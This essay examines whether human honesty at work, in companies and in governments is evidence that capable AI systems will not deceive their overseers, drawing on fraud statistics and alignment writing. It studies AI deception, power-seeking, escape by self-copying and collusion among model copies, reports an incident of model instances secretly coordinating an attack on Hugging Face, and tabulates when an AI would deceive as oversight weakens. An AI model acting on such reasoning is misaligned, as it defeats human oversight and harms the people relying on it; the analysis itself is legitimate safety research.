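These studies of workplace misconduct have a weakness that the dice studies do not. They mostly rely on what workers admit or what supervisors notice, and a clever employee who steals carefully will show up in neither. This creates a selection problem, because the better people are at deceiving, the less likely they are to appear in the data.

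Suppose equally diligent auditors check 1,000 able accountants and 1,000 ordinary ones. Twenty of the ordinary accountants commit fraud, and the auditors catch half of them. Fifty of the able ones commit fraud, but they hide it better, and the auditors catch only a fifth. The records will show ten offenders in each group, so anyone who relies on them will conclude that ability makes no difference to honesty, even though the able accountants were two and a half times as likely to commit fraud.

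The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes the largest collection of such cases. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, its members supplied details of 2,402 frauds in 143 countries and territories that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. All were committed by people against the organisations they worked for. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median loss was $104,000 and the average was $1,457,000, so a small number of very large frauds account for much of the money.

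Median losses were larger among people with higher rank and longer service. Ordinary employees caused a median loss of $50,000, and owners and executives one of $475,000. People in their first year caused a median loss of $50,000, compared with $200,000 for those who had stayed more than ten years. The difference by length of service resembles the accountant in the worked example, who becomes dangerous once she has learned where the auditor looks. But people with long service also have more access and more of their colleagues' trust, and someone who can approve her own payments doesn't need to be clever, so the figures can't separate skill from opportunity.

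The same figures are much weaker evidence of how often people of each rank commit fraud. Employees and managers each account for 41 per cent of the offenders, and owners and executives for 16 per cent. Since most organisations have far fewer executives than employees, executives are probably over-represented, but organisations may also call in investigators more often when the sums are large. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that 62 per cent of the offenders had at least a university degree. Judging how ability relates to fraud would also require knowing how many of their honest colleagues had degrees, which a collection of frauds does not record.

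Long-running frauds are especially costly. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, an accounting firm's summary of the ACFE figures, gives a median loss of $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for the 5 per cent that lasted more than five years. Presumably some frauds last a whole career without being caught. ACFE accepts that the true extent of fraud may never be fully measurable. Its members estimate that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud each year, which would be more than $5.5 trillion worldwide. The cases in the collection total $3.4 billion, less than a thousandth of that. Most of the gap exists because members submit only some of the cases they see, but the estimate still rests on the professional judgement of people whose job is to look at fraud.

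Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds, almost three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Much of a company's protection against fraud therefore comes from people who are willing to report it, and a fraudster has to hide it from colleagues as well as auditors.

### Companies

*How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?*, by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates how much corporate fraud stays hidden. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, after the Enron scandal. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old books carefully. If those clients were no more dishonest than other large American companies, and the new auditors' scrutiny exposed nearly all of their frauds, then comparing the rates of detected fraud in the two groups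 gives the share of fraud that is detected in normal times.

The share of frauds that normally comes to light was about one third. From this, Dyck and his co-authors estimate that about 10 per cent of large public companies in the United States are committing securities fraud in an average year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 14 per cent. The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been typical, and Dyck and his co-authors present evidence that these clients were. If the new auditors also missed some frauds, the share that normally comes to light is below a third and fraud is more common than estimated.

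One in ten is a high rate of fraud. It is compatible with the objection, since nine companies in ten are not committing such fraud at a given time, but it makes large companies a poor example of capable planners that don't deceive. The figure covers a single year, so the share of companies that commit it at some point over a few decades must be higher.

Volkswagen is the best-known recent example of a company that deceived its regulator. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing software in its diesel cars that could recognise an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the difference by driving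 a few cars on ordinary roads with portable emissions equipment on board. After they published their results in 2014, Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations for more than a year. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

The terms of the deception condition are easy to identify here. The engineers could not find a way to meet the American limits at a price and performance that would sell, so honest work was worth little to the project. The regulators tested cars in a laboratory by a published procedure, so escaping detection must have seemed very likely. The fraud also needed a number of people to build and maintain the software and keep quiet for years, and enough of them did. But one case cannot show how common such frauds are, and this one was discovered only because outsiders ran a test that the software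 had not been built to recognise.

### How much of the premise survives

Small deceptions are common, so the objection's claim that people and companies mostly don't deceive their overseers is too simple. When people roll a die in private and earn a modest reward based on the number they report, almost any group will exaggerate its rolls, and in the call centre many employees cheated more as soon as it seemed safer. Yet people cheat far less than they could get away with. This needs explaining, because a planner that weighed only the payoff and the risk would not give up three-quarters of the money it could gain by lying.

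Large deceptions seem to be rare among individuals, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The experiments that avoid the selection problem involve small stakes, such as half-hours of leave or a few banknotes, while nearly everything known about large frauds comes from people who got caught. The best reason to think such frauds are unusual may be the indirect evidence that businesses keep letting people like the accountant handle their money, and most of these businesses don't go bankrupt. The claim is weaker for companies, if around a tenth of the largest ones are committing fraud at any one time.

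Within the ordinary human range, studies find that abler people are not much more deceptive than others, which is all the objector needs to show about ability. In the dice experiments abler people are clearly less dishonest, while the meta-analyses find roughly no relationship and an occasional study finds a positive one. These results are evidence against any argument that skill at planning is enough by itself to produce deception. They are weaker evidence against the argument that agents turn to deception only once they can reliably beat their overseers, because hardly anyone in these samples could do that, and those who could would be the hardest to find. The fraud figures give some support to a more modest worry, that people with more power and experience do much more damage when they deceive.

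## The reply that AI goals are further from their overseers' goals

Perhaps the accountant is honest because she has little to gain by stealing. Her salary already buys most of what she wants, and she would be sorry to see the company fail. An AI system might want things its developers would never give it. It would then gain far more by deceiving them, and her honesty would be poor evidence about what it will do. This reply is a claim about S − H, the goal divergence in the deception condition.

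### Why an employee has little to gain

People who are paid properly for honest work already get much of what they might otherwise steal, so H starts fairly high. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable organisations make sure that people can feed themselves by cooperating. Hunger has nothing to do with the employer's aims, but it does no harm when all the employees can afford food.

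Stolen money also does less for the accountant as the sum grows. The first hundred thousand might clear her mortgage, but the tenth hundred thousand would sit in an account she rarely looks at. Grace's remark that taking over the universe is a poor way to find romance was mostly about the effort involved, but romance also doesn't require much of the universe. Grace adds that people seldom plan a hundred years ahead, and that short-term goals give little reason to gather power. Someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game she is playing should not spend the time raising money for better chess lessons.

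The accountant's aims also overlap with her employer's. She likes some of her colleagues and does not want them to lose their jobs, so a fraud that sank the company would be worth less to her, which lowers S. This overlap is different from intrinsic restraint, which would make her reluctant to deceive even a company she disliked.

None of this makes S − H zero. Many of the executives in the fraud examiners' records were presumably well paid already, yet they stole more than their staff did.

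Companies are a similar case. Grace says their goals are clearly not aligned with human goals but overlap with them enough that many people are broadly in favour of companies existing. A supermarket that cares only about profit still has to sell food that people want to eat. Its goals may overlap much less with those of the inspector who checks its fridges, and the inspector is the one it would have reason to deceive.

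So we can't reliably tell how much an agent would gain from deception by how strange its goals look. In another of Grace's examples, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could both be happy with red cubes, as long as there is enough energy for both projects. An AI system that simply wanted money might have a very good reason to deceive people, even though one with a bizarre goal might have none.

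### Drives that fit only in training

The best-known case for a large divergence is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares runs. Developers adjust a modern AI system repeatedly until its behaviour earns high ratings, rather than writing goals into its code. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to good behaviour in training. The same drives may produce entirely different behaviour when the system becomes more capable or has options that it never had in training. We can call this the alien-drives argument.

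*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critique of the book, illustrates the worry with a system that could replace people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. Developers could not have trained this behavior out of the system, because it could not make puppets during training.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection. Our ancestors evolved appetites for sex and calories, which led to surviving children in the environment they lived in. Now that people have contraception and ice cream, they can satisfy both appetites without reproducing. This example involves no deception. The alien-drives argument is about where goals come from, and to support the conclusion that AI will deceive, it has to be combined with the consequentialist deception argument.

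The critique disputes the comparison on the grounds that the drives selection produced have carried over to modern life fairly well. Most people still want children, usually their own, even though they could ask a sperm bank for a genetically superior father. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) points to a different weakness in the comparison. Natural selection could not have made people want genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept, whereas language models learn early on from human writing what honesty and helpfulness are. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but he thinks that learning the concept so early makes it more likely to shape the system's motivations.

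How far the drives have to miss is unclear. According to *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, an online supplement to the book, the argument is that AI preferences will differ at least slightly from what anyone intended, and that small differences will be enough for AI systems to prefer a world without people. But in a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says current technology is too poor for a near miss to be likely. He expects AI goals to be roughly right in training but very different from what developers hoped for when a system pursues them to the extreme outside training.

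Grace doubts that small differences would be so bad. An old argument for the fragility of human values is that a future designed without one of them, such as the dislike of boredom, could be worthless. She replies that a face without a nose also looks terrible, but programs trained on photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. A person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. People's values also differ, so an AI system's values could be quite far from a particular person's and still be no worse than a stranger's. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share the goals its developers are training it to have, because its real goals could be almost anything.

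### Goals that more resources always serve

A goal can also be dangerous because no amount of resources fully satisfies it. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Probably not." A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but few people stockpile oxygen at home. Wealth and the admiration of others are harder to get enough of. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent with many preferences will always want more if even one of them is impossible to satisfy. Even a superintelligence that wanted only to paint one car red could spend extra energy checking that the car was red and defending it against anyone who might paint it blue.

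This reasoning also applies to people, whom the supplement uses as its example. The accountant is insatiable by this standard, since she would nearly always take a little more money if it were free. If that were enough to make an agent deceive its overseers, she would be a thief. Whether she steals depends on how much the extra money is worth to her.

Suppose that honest work is worth 100 to the accountant, as before, and that R times the money it brings her is worth 160R/(R + 0.6). She always prefers more money, but no amount is worth more than 160 to her. Suppose that honest work is also worth 100 to an AI system, but that the system values resources in proportion to their quantity, so R times as much is worth 100R. Getting caught is worth −400 to both. The table shows how likely each must be to escape detection before deception is worth more than honesty.

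| Gain from successful deception | Intrinsic restraint | Accountant deceives if p is above | AI system deceives if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times honest work | 30 | 96.2% | 37.9% |
| 10 times honest work | 60 | never | 40% |
| 1,000 times honest work | 30 | 94.7% | 0.53% |
| 1,000 times honest work | 60 | never | 0.56% |

A theft a hundred times larger hardly changes the accountant's decision, because her S rises only from about 151 to about 160. But the AI system's S rises from 1,000 to 100,000, so the system would gamble even if its chance of success were less than one in a hundred. Doubling its restraint makes almost no difference. Its restraint would have to be at least 99,900 to keep it honest when success is certain.

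The example favours the reply in two ways. It assumes strict proportion, which is extreme, and many goals that are never fully satisfied are more like the accountant's. The table also holds restraint fixed. If an AI system's restraint grew with the temptation, as people's seemed to in the lost-wallet experiments, a large S would be less dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not need S − H to be large, because they imagine a superintelligence that could take whatever it wanted with almost no loss or risk to itself. If p = 1 and c = 0, the deception condition reduces to S > H, so any desire that honesty leaves unsatisfied is enough. But then the argument depends more on the system's power than on how far its goals are from its overseers' goals.

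When an AI system's deception could fail, whether it tries depends greatly on whether its goals are easy for developers to satisfy. Redwood Research gives the example of a system that wants a grader to give its work a high score. Developers did not intend this goal, but they could promise the system a high score for as long as they don't catch it doing anything dangerous. Suppose that the best possible score is worth 1 to the system, getting caught is worth 0, and the developers promise it something worth 0.99. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they will keep the promise, honesty is worth about 0.89. Even with no restraint against deception, it would deceive them only if its chance of success were above 89 per cent. If it thought there was only a 50 per cent chance that they would keep the promise, a 50 per cent chance of success would be enough.

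A salary does roughly the same for the accountant, but it doesn't satisfy an employee who secretly wants to own the company. The method has a similar weakness. If nine-tenths of a system's unwanted motivation is easy to satisfy and the rest is a desire for power, then satisfying the first part leaves the desire for power to drive its behavior, although the system would still have a comfortable position to lose. Redwood Research does not expect the method to work once AI systems are vastly more powerful than humanity.

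### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith wrote his essay shortly before he joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and spoke only for himself. He thinks it quite plausible that AI systems will have alien drives. He also accepts that a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would create a world of roughly no value to people. But he thinks developers only need a system that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to lie, escape or seize power, not one whose long-term goals they would be happy to see pursued without limit.

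He describes an agent's incentives with four quantities that correspond closely to terms in the deception condition. Satisfaction with the best safe option is like H, ambition is like S, aversion to failure depends on F, and inhibition is like c. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares show at most that an AI system would have some ambition. In his view, they then assume that the system would act on this ambition, although inhibition and aversion to failure might outweigh it.

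The inhibition he wants applies to actions, not their results. Someone who refuses to lie considers whether what she is about to say is a lie. She is not trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number she tells, so she would refuse to lie now even if this led her to tell five lies later. An AI system could treat its instructions in the same way. If its owner told it to make money over ten years without breaking the law, it would plan for the long term because it was told to, and it would drop any plan that involved a crime.

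Carlsmith argues that an inhibition like this can work even if the concepts behind it are slightly strange. He imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in certain other cases. Honest people also disagree about odd cases, and we don't conclude that those whose concept of honesty is slightly off will betray us. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make on pictures altered to fool them, but they still recognise most new photographs of cats. Rejecting lies is more like saying whether something is a cat than like producing the most catlike image possible, and he suspects that a flawed concept does less damage in the first kind of task.

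This is a good answer to the claim that alien drives guarantee disaster, but it does not make S − H any smaller. The divergence may still be large, and c has to outweigh it. Carlsmith acknowledges that this could fail. A planner that is forbidden to lie can look for a way to seize power without saying anything it counts as a lie, which is close to the problem Soares described in *Deep Deceptiveness*. An inhibition can also be too weak for an unusually large temptation, like a restraint of 60 in the table. Carlsmith doesn't think absolute prohibitions are the solution, since a system that could never risk breaking a rule might be too cautious to be useful.

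Yudkowsky and Soares have answered a similar objection, that today's AI systems are strange mostly in extreme cases. In online material that Carlsmith quotes, they reply that a superintelligence would constantly be in extreme cases, because its intelligence would give it options unlike anything in its training. Carlsmith finds this plausible but thinks the problem is avoidable. He suggests that developers might be able to make a system more capable only while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at that level, and then give it more freedom.

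He also hopes that moderately capable AI systems can help make their successors safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this kind of plan in a passage of their book that *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes. They say that an AI able to solve the problem would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving the problem. So the disagreement is partly about how capable a useful assistant has to be. Carlsmith himself says that relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to refuse power seems extremely dangerous.

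People do not meet the higher standard either. The same critique proposes a "god emperor test", which an agent passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even when it could rule as it liked. The critique says that most people would fail, including ethical ones, and gives the example of a seemingly kind college friend who said he would kill everyone and replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Someone like that might still be a good accountant. Employers have never had to find out what their staff would do with absolute power, so the honesty of employees is not evidence that their deepest goals match anyone else's.

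### What the reply has to establish

Soares's argument began with competence, and explaining the accountant's honesty by her modest and familiar goals changes that argument. Under the changed argument, two equally capable systems could behave quite differently. The prediction that capable AI will deceive then depends on a claim about which goals training produces, and that claim needs its own evidence. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, lists the difficulty of alignment among three open questions that they do not conclusively settle.

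A theory of how training shapes goals could support this reply if it were detailed enough to predict how far, and in what direction, an AI's goals will differ from its overseers'. Carlsmith objects that the book mostly argues that an AI system's goals will not carry over perfectly to every new situation. That falls well short of showing that they will fail disastrously in the situations that matter. Any such theory also has to fit the fact that machine learning systems often perform well on inputs unlike those in their training.

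An AI's goals could diverge from its overseers' goals because they fit its reward signal too loosely or because they match it too closely. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes the second failure in a hypothetical system designed to learn somewhat as brains do. If the reward signal includes human approval, the system might force people to approve of it. More accurate training would help with the first failure but could make the second worse. A defender of the reply has to say which failure to expect, since evidence for one may count against the other.

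Developers might also create ambitious goals on purpose, which is the route to long-term goals that Carlsmith takes most seriously. Customers will want AI systems that can run projects for years, and a system that pursues a result for years has some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. But such projects are far less ambitious than a plan for the whole future of the universe, for which he sees no strong commercial demand. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If buyers of AI feel the same, the market will reward developers for keeping S − H small.

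The most direct support would come from measuring what AI systems want. Carlsmith suggests training a system on one set of situations and then testing what it chooses in quite different ones, which is safe as long as none of the choices is dangerous. Redwood Research proposes offering the system a choice between a guaranteed payment for cooperating and a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap outcome it wants most. Developers would adjust the payment until the system is indifferent, which would show how much it takes to make honest work nearly as good for the system as anything they could cheaply provide.

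The essay reports a small trial with Claude Opus 4.6. In one of two attempts, the model rejected both options and said it had no such preferences. In the other, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for completing the task, and the experimenter paid. The model may have been telling the truth, but a system with large ambitions would also have good reason to give such modest answers, just as an embezzler would have good reason to tell her employer that she was happy with her salary.

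## The reply that people lack the power to deceive and win

The accountant may also be honest because she would probably be caught if she stole. Even if she badly wanted the money and felt no guilt, she would have to get past an auditor, a bank, her colleagues and the police, any of whom could end her career. A defender of the consequentialist deception argument can say that an AI system strong enough to beat its overseers would behave worse than she does, even if it wanted the same things.

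In the deception condition, p (the chance of escaping detection) and F (the value of being caught) both depend on the agent's relative power, meaning its ability to escape detection, punishment and correction by its overseers. A lack of power therefore affects p and F, but S, H and c can stay the same.

### What holds one person back

The accountant can invent a supplier by herself, but she would need help to take over the company. Each person she approached could refuse, ask for a share or report her. Seizing a country takes far more help. A modern soldier is much deadlier than one with a sword, yet no single soldier can take over even a small city, and a coup leader has to persuade much of the army to join. The plotters also have reason to distrust one another, since they are all willing to break promises.

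An AI system might find accomplices more easily than a person, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. In July 2026, instances of OpenAI models that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, and several hundred of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. According to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, more than 90 per cent of the agents on the shared message board at the time took part. A person who proposed a crime to several hundred colleagues could expect at least one of them to report it. But if each copy of a model wants resources for itself, being copies gives them no extra reason to cooperate.

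The accountant also works among people who may notice what she is doing, and tips from such people exposed many of the frauds in the fraud examiners' records. An AI system could do a year's bookkeeping overnight with nobody around, and a person checking it the next morning could read only a small sample. However, developers can log everything the system writes, including any reasoning it writes out, whereas nobody can log the accountant's thoughts. Another AI system can then read the whole log as fast as the first one writes it.

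Copying could also weaken punishment. A system that had copied itself to computers outside its developers' control might lose little when they shut down the original, provided it cared about results and not about which copy achieved them. A system that has not escaped is in a much worse position than an embezzler, because its developers can retrain it until its goals change, which no employer can do to a person. F may therefore be lower for such a system than for a person.

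Running as many copies can help or hurt a system that tries to deceive. Suppose 1,000 copies each try one deception with a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping detection. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all go undetected is about 37 per cent, and a single discovery could lead the developers to investigate every copy. The copies would do much better if they could agree to wait for the best of their thousand opportunities.

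The accountant also faces an auditor who is probably about as clever as she is and has read about the same frauds. Grace's remark that the cleverest people are not far ahead of everyone else is partly about such rivals. An AI system far ahead of every human auditor would not face such a rival, though it might face other AI systems of similar ability. People who find the reply convincing tend to expect those systems to join in the deception, while people who are unconvinced tend to expect at least some of them to report it.

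### Obedience that lasts as long as punishment

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated this reply in 2026 with a parable about Nicholas Decker, who blogs about economics. Decker had compared AI alignment to aviation safety, where engineers fix faults as they appear and need no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. In the parable, Decker falls into Hell and the demons enslave him. They take hours over tasks he can do in a minute, but they are nine feet tall and he has no hope of fighting them. They beat him when he makes mistakes and beat him harder when he tries to escape, so after a while he stops making mistakes and stops trying to escape.

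He then learns that about ten thousand demons plan to make ten million copies of him and his friends, and to give the copies super-strength. He asks several demons whether they are afraid of a revolt. They are not, because beating has solved every problem so far and he has not tried to escape for months. When he suggests that slaves who obey while they are weak might revolt once they are strong, an old demon hits him with a club and concludes that this has cured him of wanting to revolt.

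The demons have good evidence about how Decker behaves when they can beat him, but they mistake it for evidence about what he wants. The beatings have made escape attempts a bad bet by lowering F, but the demons think the beatings have changed his goals or given him a conscience.

The parable is persuasive because readers already know that a slave wants to be free. A sceptic would dispute that an AI has a comparable desire, since it might have no strong desire that training leaves untouched. Alexander does not claim to know whether it does. He writes that a child punished for stealing cookies might become afraid of cookies, learn not to get caught, or come to understand that stealing is wrong, and that nobody knows in detail which of these AI training resembles. He also mentions that a few slaves died defending their masters even during successful revolts.

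The same change in conduct can happen without any secret longing for freedom, as an example using the accountant's numbers shows. Suppose an AI system does her job and has her aims, so that honest work is worth 100 to it and successful deception is worth 150. Its relative power grows in four stages. The last two columns give the value of deception for a system with an intrinsic restraint of 30 and for one with 60.

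| Stage | p | F | Deception, c = 30 | Deception, c = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close supervision | 80% | −400 | 10 | −20 |
| Overseers check less often | 90% | −400 | 65 | 35 |
| Overseers find it costly to replace the system | 90% | −100 | 95 | 65 |
| Overseers cannot manage without it | 90% | 0 | 105 | 75 |

The system with a restraint of 30 is honest at the first three stages and deceives its overseers at the fourth, when deception becomes worth more than 100. Its goals and conscience stay the same throughout, and it gets no better at hiding deception between the second stage and the fourth. The only change between those stages is how much its overseers can do to it if they find out.

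Overseers who recorded only its conduct would see it act honestly for three stages and would have no warning of what came next, even though the advantage of honesty had shrunk from 90 to 35 and then to 5. During those stages, they also could not tell it apart from the system with a restraint of 60, which stays honest at every stage because its restraint exceeds the goal divergence of 50. So the reply does not show that power corrupts every agent.

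### Companies and governments

Grace asked anyone who thinks companies are a poor comparison to say what AI systems have that companies lack. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that companies have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A company has fairly few people. They could be dangerous if they coordinated extremely well, but they only partly share one another's values, and getting them to work together is hard.

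Jenner and Treutlein expect AI systems to have no such limit, because people will keep wanting harder things done. One party might use an AI system that places advertisements well enough to win an election. The other party would then get one too, and winning would take a more capable system. At some point, they argue, the tasks will be harder than disempowering humanity would be, and systems that can do them will be dangerous unless developers have aligned them.

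This is the kind of answer Grace wanted, since it specifies how capable a system must be before the comparison with companies stops applying. But it works better for takeover than for deception. Volkswagen fooled its regulator for years while being far less powerful than humanity. To deceive, an agent only has to be stronger than whoever checks its work, as some companies already are.

The level of ability that makes an AI system dangerous may also rise over time. A reader of the response pointed out that people will get better at controlling AI systems and may use some of them to control others, so a system that could overpower the world in 2022 might not be able to do so later. One of the two authors conceded that they had not dealt with this well, but expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to manage it.

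Governments may be a better comparison than companies. Those of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and governments have a much worse record. Some have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, and some have brought disaster on their own populations. Companies have no nuclear weapons, partly because governments would not let them have any. Like the accountant, companies behave relatively well with a stronger party above them. A sceptic can answer that no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, so even the most powerful human organisations have so far met resistance.

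### Rulers with fewer checks

If the reply is right, people who escape their overseers should behave worse. Presidents near the end of their last permitted term are a useful test, because they command the army and the police but are supposed to give up power on a known date. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, followed 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onward. At least a third of those who reached the end of their term tried to stay in office. Outside the world's strongest democracies, about half did.

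In *Comparative Continuismo*, McKie counted 207 presidents in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia who had reached the end of their terms since their countries adopted or restored term limits. Of these, 30 per cent tried to get around the limits and 70 per cent stepped down. The two studies cover different countries and periods, and may also define an attempt differently. Versteeg and colleagues include presidents who delayed elections or installed a successor they could control.

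Either figure is far higher than the conduct of ordinary employees would suggest. But politics attracts ambitious people, so presidents tell us little about what the accountant would do with an army. The presidents who stepped down are also hard to interpret, because some may have respected the constitution and others may have expected to fail. Versteeg and colleagues found that about a third of the attempts failed, in the vast majority of cases because of widespread popular resistance. Courts mostly could not stop them. So even a head of state has overseers of a sort, and the 70 per cent figure doesn't measure how many presidents would leave office if nobody could make them.

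Versteeg and colleagues report that none of the presidents in the larger study simply ignored the constitution. All of them showed it nominal respect, for example by passing a new constitution and claiming that it had reset the count of their terms. This looks a lot like what Soares fears from a trained aversion, which is that the rule remains in force but a capable agent with enough options finds a way round it.

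Comparing different rulers can't separate the effects of power from those of character, but Leopold II ruled two countries at once. From 1885 to 1908, he was both king of the Belgians and personal owner of the Congo Free State. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, contrasts how living conditions improved in Belgium during his reign with the brutal tyranny he set up in the Congo. Bueno de Mesquita explains the difference by arguing that rulers aim first to stay in power. Leopold needed broad support in Belgium, so he had to provide good policies there. In the Congo he needed the support of only a few people. In *Dateline Congo*, a popular account, Bueno de Mesquita argues that such a ruler does best by enriching those few, even if everyone else suffers.

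The case fits the reply well, since Leopold behaved very differently under different checks. But it does not quite hold his goals constant. Bueno de Mesquita offers his account as an alternative to one based on racism, but if Leopold cared less about Africans than about Belgians, then his aims differed between the two countries, as did the checks on him. It is also a single case, which scholars study because the contrast is so extreme.

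### Clever agents and weak principals

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson responded to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable targets so effectively that people gradually lose control of society. Hanson thinks that people who worry about powerful agents have ignored a large body of economic research. Economists have studied for decades what happens when an agent (the person hired) knows things that the principal (the person hiring) can't see. The agent can then earn an agency rent, which is income beyond what it would take to hire the agent if the principal could see everything.

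Hanson writes that this research has not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, other things being equal. In economic models, agents usually reason perfectly and usually earn modest rents. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom. He argues that it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing abler managers, and he suspects that the child does better.

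Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* (2019) that this had gone badly for several real children. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and then probably had him killed. King Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, was ten when his chief administrator deposed him after a 36-day reign. More broadly, Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents within strong institutions that punish serious betrayal, so Hanson's conclusion depends on whether such institutions can restrain AI.

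A commenter replied that a list of deposed children suffers from obvious selection bias. Advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too, so the question is whether they depose children more often. If they don't, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser may make little difference. Neither Armstrong nor the commenter gives the rates.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, examined the research and consulted several economists who work on it. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Hanson has said that such models exist and do not show huge extra rents, but two papers are little evidence. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do and that somebody will enforce the contract. In the deception condition, this roughly means assuming that F stays low,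 so we cannot use such models to predict what happens when a principal loses the power to punish.

Carlier and Davidson also warn that small changes in assumptions can completely change a model's results, and they conclude that the research provides little evidence for or against the AI scenarios. But some of their points count against the pessimists. A principal who can choose among many otherwise identical AI agents could make them compete, which would reduce the agents' rents. Carlier and Davidson also expect people to stop using AI systems once they find that agreements with those systems can't be enforced. That would help more against open defiance than against deception, because people can't respond to deception they haven't discovered.

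Hanson's list of what makes agents harder to manage is more useful here than his claim about intelligence. It includes information and actions that the principal can't see, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who coordinate easily. A capable AI system might be harder to manage in all three ways. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt still treats principal-agent theory, together with the common law of agency, as a robust framework for many of the problems that AI agents raise.

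### Why a powerful agent might prefer to trade

An agent that could win a fight may still do better by trading. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, made this case in a comment under Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). An AI system that wanted paperclips could sell its labour, become rich and buy a vast number of them. Taking over the world by force would mean paying for a war, risking defeat, and facing every other person and AI system that stood to lose. He does not assume that AI systems will be weak or share human values.

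Barnett makes his own proves-too-much objection. He argues that if powerful agents with different values always had reason to seize control, history would contain far more attempts than it does. His values differ from those of almost everyone else on Earth, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him.

Barnett argues that H in the deception condition is high and rises with ability, since more capable workers earn more. He adds that easier conquest doesn't necessarily make an agent choose it, because its advantage over compromise may shrink at the same time. Weak opponents are easy to defeat, but they also pose little threat, and a strong agent can get good terms from them without conquest.

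In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a model from political science to work out when such compromises fail. Suppose an AI system and humanity are disputing resources worth 100. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 40 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40. Different goals alone are therefore not enough to cause a war.

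Now suppose both sides expect the system's chance of winning to reach 90 per cent next year. Fighting will then be worth 80 to the system, so it will accept no less, and humanity can expect at most 20. Humanity could get 40 by fighting today. Unless the system can credibly promise not to use its future strength, humanity has a reason to attack first. Goldstein thinks problems like this are especially likely with AI, because its abilities may grow quickly and are hard to measure. The two sides may also lack the shared customs that help human enemies limit their wars.

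Goldstein does not apply the model to systems far more powerful than people, which Goldstein compares to humans stepping on anthills. If a system were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, then fighting would be worth the full 100 to it, and no compromise could match that. Barnett's case for trade is therefore strongest while the system could still lose or suffer serious damage.

The argument also gives AI systems more reason to avoid war than to be honest. Barnett limits it to violent or unlawful takeover. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that AI systems might gain control by persuasion, or by lobbying for laws that suited them. Deception takes far fewer resources than war, and people who trade peacefully still lie about what they are selling. An AI system that became rich by lawful work might never attack anyone but still hide a good deal from its customers.

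### How the odds, alternatives and inhibitions combine

Carlsmith's account of power-seeking covers both Alexander's worry and Barnett's. His main example is an AI system deciding whether to take over the world, but he says the same framework applies to deceiving people. The system must first be able to make and carry out plans, it must think of taking over, and it must care about results far enough ahead for taking over to be useful. Its decision then depends on its chance of success, p, and on four incentives close to H, S, F and c. Carlsmith used the same four incentives again in his answer to Yudkowsky and Soares.

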